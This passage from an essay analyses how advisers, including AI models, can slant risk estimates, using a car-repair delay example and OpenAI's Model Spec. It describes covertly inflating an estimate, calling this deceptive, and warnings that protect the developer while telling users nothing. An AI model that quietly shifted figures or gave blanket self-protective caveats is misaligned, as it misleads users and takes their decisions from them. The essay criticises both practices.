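An adviser can stress the downside by shifting the estimate, by putting the bad case first, or by recommending a margin. These methods differ in how much they mislead the owner and in who decides how much a delay matters.

| Act | Example | What the owner may believe | Who weighs the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the estimate | "It should take about 18 days." | There is a 64% chance of missing day 14, when the true figure is 32% | The adviser, without telling the owner |
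| Putting the bad case first | "One repair in ten takes more than 25 days. Half are done within 10." | The truth, if they take in both sentences | The owner |
| Recommending a margin | "If a day short costs you four times as much as a day too many, book a hire car for 18 days." | The truth about the recommendation and its basis | The owner, who can change the ratio |

The 64% assumes that the owner takes 18 days as the median and pictures the usual spread around it.

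A shifted estimate also affects decisions that the adviser didn't have in mind. Suppose the owner needs the car by day 12 and is comparing the erratic garage with the steady one, whose median is 12.2 days. The erratic garage is more likely to finish in time, but an owner who thought it typically took 18 days would choose the steady one.

One way to test for deception is to ask whether the advice would still work if the adviser explained it. If an adviser that raised its estimate admitted, "I said 18 days, but my middle estimate is 10," the owner would go back to 10 and add their own margin. An adviser that only stressed the downside could say, "I mentioned the slow repairs first because delays often cost more," without making either figure less useful. Raising the estimate works only if the owner doesn't know about it, which is a good reason to call it deceptive even when the adviser means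 well.

Putting the bad case first passes this test only if the usual case follows. Kirkebøen's study of survival curves suggests that describing only one tail can shift the whole range a reader expects towards that tail. People who skim may stop after one sentence, so it is safer to put both figures in the first: "It usually takes about 10 days, but one repair in ten takes more than 25." Where the order could cause distress, as with a prognosis, the adviser can ask the person which figure to give first.

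The recommendation in the table is honest because it states its assumption. Betz notes that once a value assumption is in the "if" part of a conditional, the scientist no longer asserts it. Without the condition, "Book a hire car for 18 days" would be a guess about the owner presented as advice about the repair. This would be less of a problem if the owner had asked what to do, since they would at least know they were getting a recommendation.

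Respect for people's choices is also a reason to give some warnings they didn't ask for, because they can't prepare for a risk they have never heard of. The adviser can mention the risk once, with a probability, and then leave the decision to them. Repeating the warning after they have decided pressures them without telling them anything new.

### What OpenAI's published principles imply

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI lists "expressing uncertainty" as one way to reduce the harm from errors such as wrong medication doses, and giving users the information they need "to make their own informed decisions" as another. The company also prefers rules that context can override, partly to avoid being "paternalistic". When it announced an earlier version in February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models should work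 to understand users' goals and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

These principles count against quietly changing 10 days to 18. They support giving the owner both figures and asking about the stakes. Putting the downside first by default could also be consistent with them, if an owner who asked for just the usual time got only that. But the principles don't settle whether a range should be longer on one side or which end should come first, because an owner can make an informed decision with the figures in either order.

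OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI acknowledges in the October version of the Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it, so the Spec is better evidence of how the company wants its models to behave than of how they will behave for users.

Product updates raise the same questions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that a February update made GPT-5.2 Instant better at "placing the most important info upfront" when people ask for advice. A March update gave GPT-5.3 Instant fewer unnecessary caveats. In the repair example, the most important information could be the median time or the risk of a long delay. The wedding guest needs to know that one repair in ten takes more than 25 days, though that caveat might be unnecessary for the shopper.

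In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the *Model Spec*. A poor record at estimating the likelihood of extreme outcomes would be a limit worth telling users about.

### One slant repeated to millions

A mechanic who always exaggerates delays affects one garage's customers, and some of them can talk to people who use a more optimistic mechanic. OpenAI says its systems interact with "hundreds of millions of users". If one model exaggerates delays, it shifts all its users' decisions in the same direction, and there may be few advisers with a different bias to offset it.

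Suppose a million owners ask whether their cars will be ready by day 14, and 1% of them are wedding guests while the rest are shoppers, with the costs in the earlier example. If the adviser tells everyone that the car should be ready, the guests lose a total of €3 million compared with their best decisions. If it tells everyone to assume the car will be late, the shoppers lose about €4 million. If 5% are wedding guests, the first loss rises to €15 million and the second falls to €3.8 million. Which message loses less money therefore depends on the share of wedding guests, and both do worse than giving the 32% chance, which each owner can apply to their own case.

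Advice can also change the conditions that justified it. If a million owners booked hire cars for 18 days instead of 10, they would book 8 million extra days, about 5.4 million of them unnecessary. Booking 18 days is still right for each owner if a missing day costs four times as much as an unneeded one. But if many of them lived in the same area, the extra demand could push up prices or leave other people without cars, and the four-to-one ratio might no longer apply.

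The argument from scale also applies to symmetric ranges, though, because a symmetric default affects decisions too. If the adviser told a million owners "10 days, give or take 5", about 280,000 would wait longer than the range suggested and about 160,000 would get their cars back sooner than it suggested. Leaving out the range would also influence what they booked. Developers who avoid stressing the downside are still choosing a message, and the number of users is a reason to check the effects of any message they choose.

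A developer could try to avoid slanting every answer the same way by having the system choose at random which end of the range to give first. Betz raises a similar possibility for scientists who face an arbitrary choice, and says it isn't obvious which values they would express by rolling a die. Random order would also let the developer measure how much order matters. But Douglas argues that people whose choices have serious consequences have a responsibility to consider those consequences. A wedding guest who got the less helpful order by chance wouldn't benefit from half the other users getting a better one.

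### Warnings that protect the developer

The October 2025 *Model Spec* lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals. This gives OpenAI a reason to warn people, and that reason may have little to do with their interests. A user who misses a wedding because the forecast was too optimistic has a clear complaint, but one who is warned too strongly and spends too much on car hire, or earns less from a cautious investment, may never notice.

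The cost-ratio rule shows how much the developer's and the owner's interests can differ. If a forecast that is a day too short costs the developer 19 times as much as one that is a day too long, the developer's best single figure is the 95th percentile, about 32 days. An owner with the 4 to 1 hire-car costs would pay about €64 more on average by booking 32 days than by booking 18. The difference could be larger if the model's forecasts were already pessimistic.

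Commercial pressure can also work in the other direction. OpenAI attributes the March 2026 update that reduced caveats to user feedback. Users may well be right that many caveats are useless, but they can dislike a warning that would have helped them. Companies that build products on the same model have their own interests. A car hire firm gains if its chatbot dwells on slow repairs, while a garage gains if its chatbot plays them down. OpenAI aims to give such companies "broad latitude" in instructing its models, within higher-level rules, and users may not be able to see those instructions.

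A warning gives the owner information only if the system is more likely to give it when the risk is real. Suppose a system warns 95% of owners whose cars are late, but also 90% of those whose cars are ready on time. An owner who starts with a 32% chance of a delay should raise it only to about 33% after a warning. If the system instead warned 80% of owners whose cars are late and 20% of the others, the same warning would raise the chance to about 65%.

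One user sees too few outcomes to calculate these rates, but can ask for the chance of a delay, the evidence behind it and the chance of an early finish. They can also ask about a routine job, such as an oil change, and see whether the warning disappears. An adviser that knows about the repair should be able to say what would change its forecast, such as whether the garage has the part in stock. A vague warning that stays the same in every case is more likely to be there to protect the developer, although it may also come from a system that can't tell risky jobs from safe ones. Outside researchers could better distinguish these explanations by asking a system the same questions with and without a company's instructions, and comparing its warnings with what happened.
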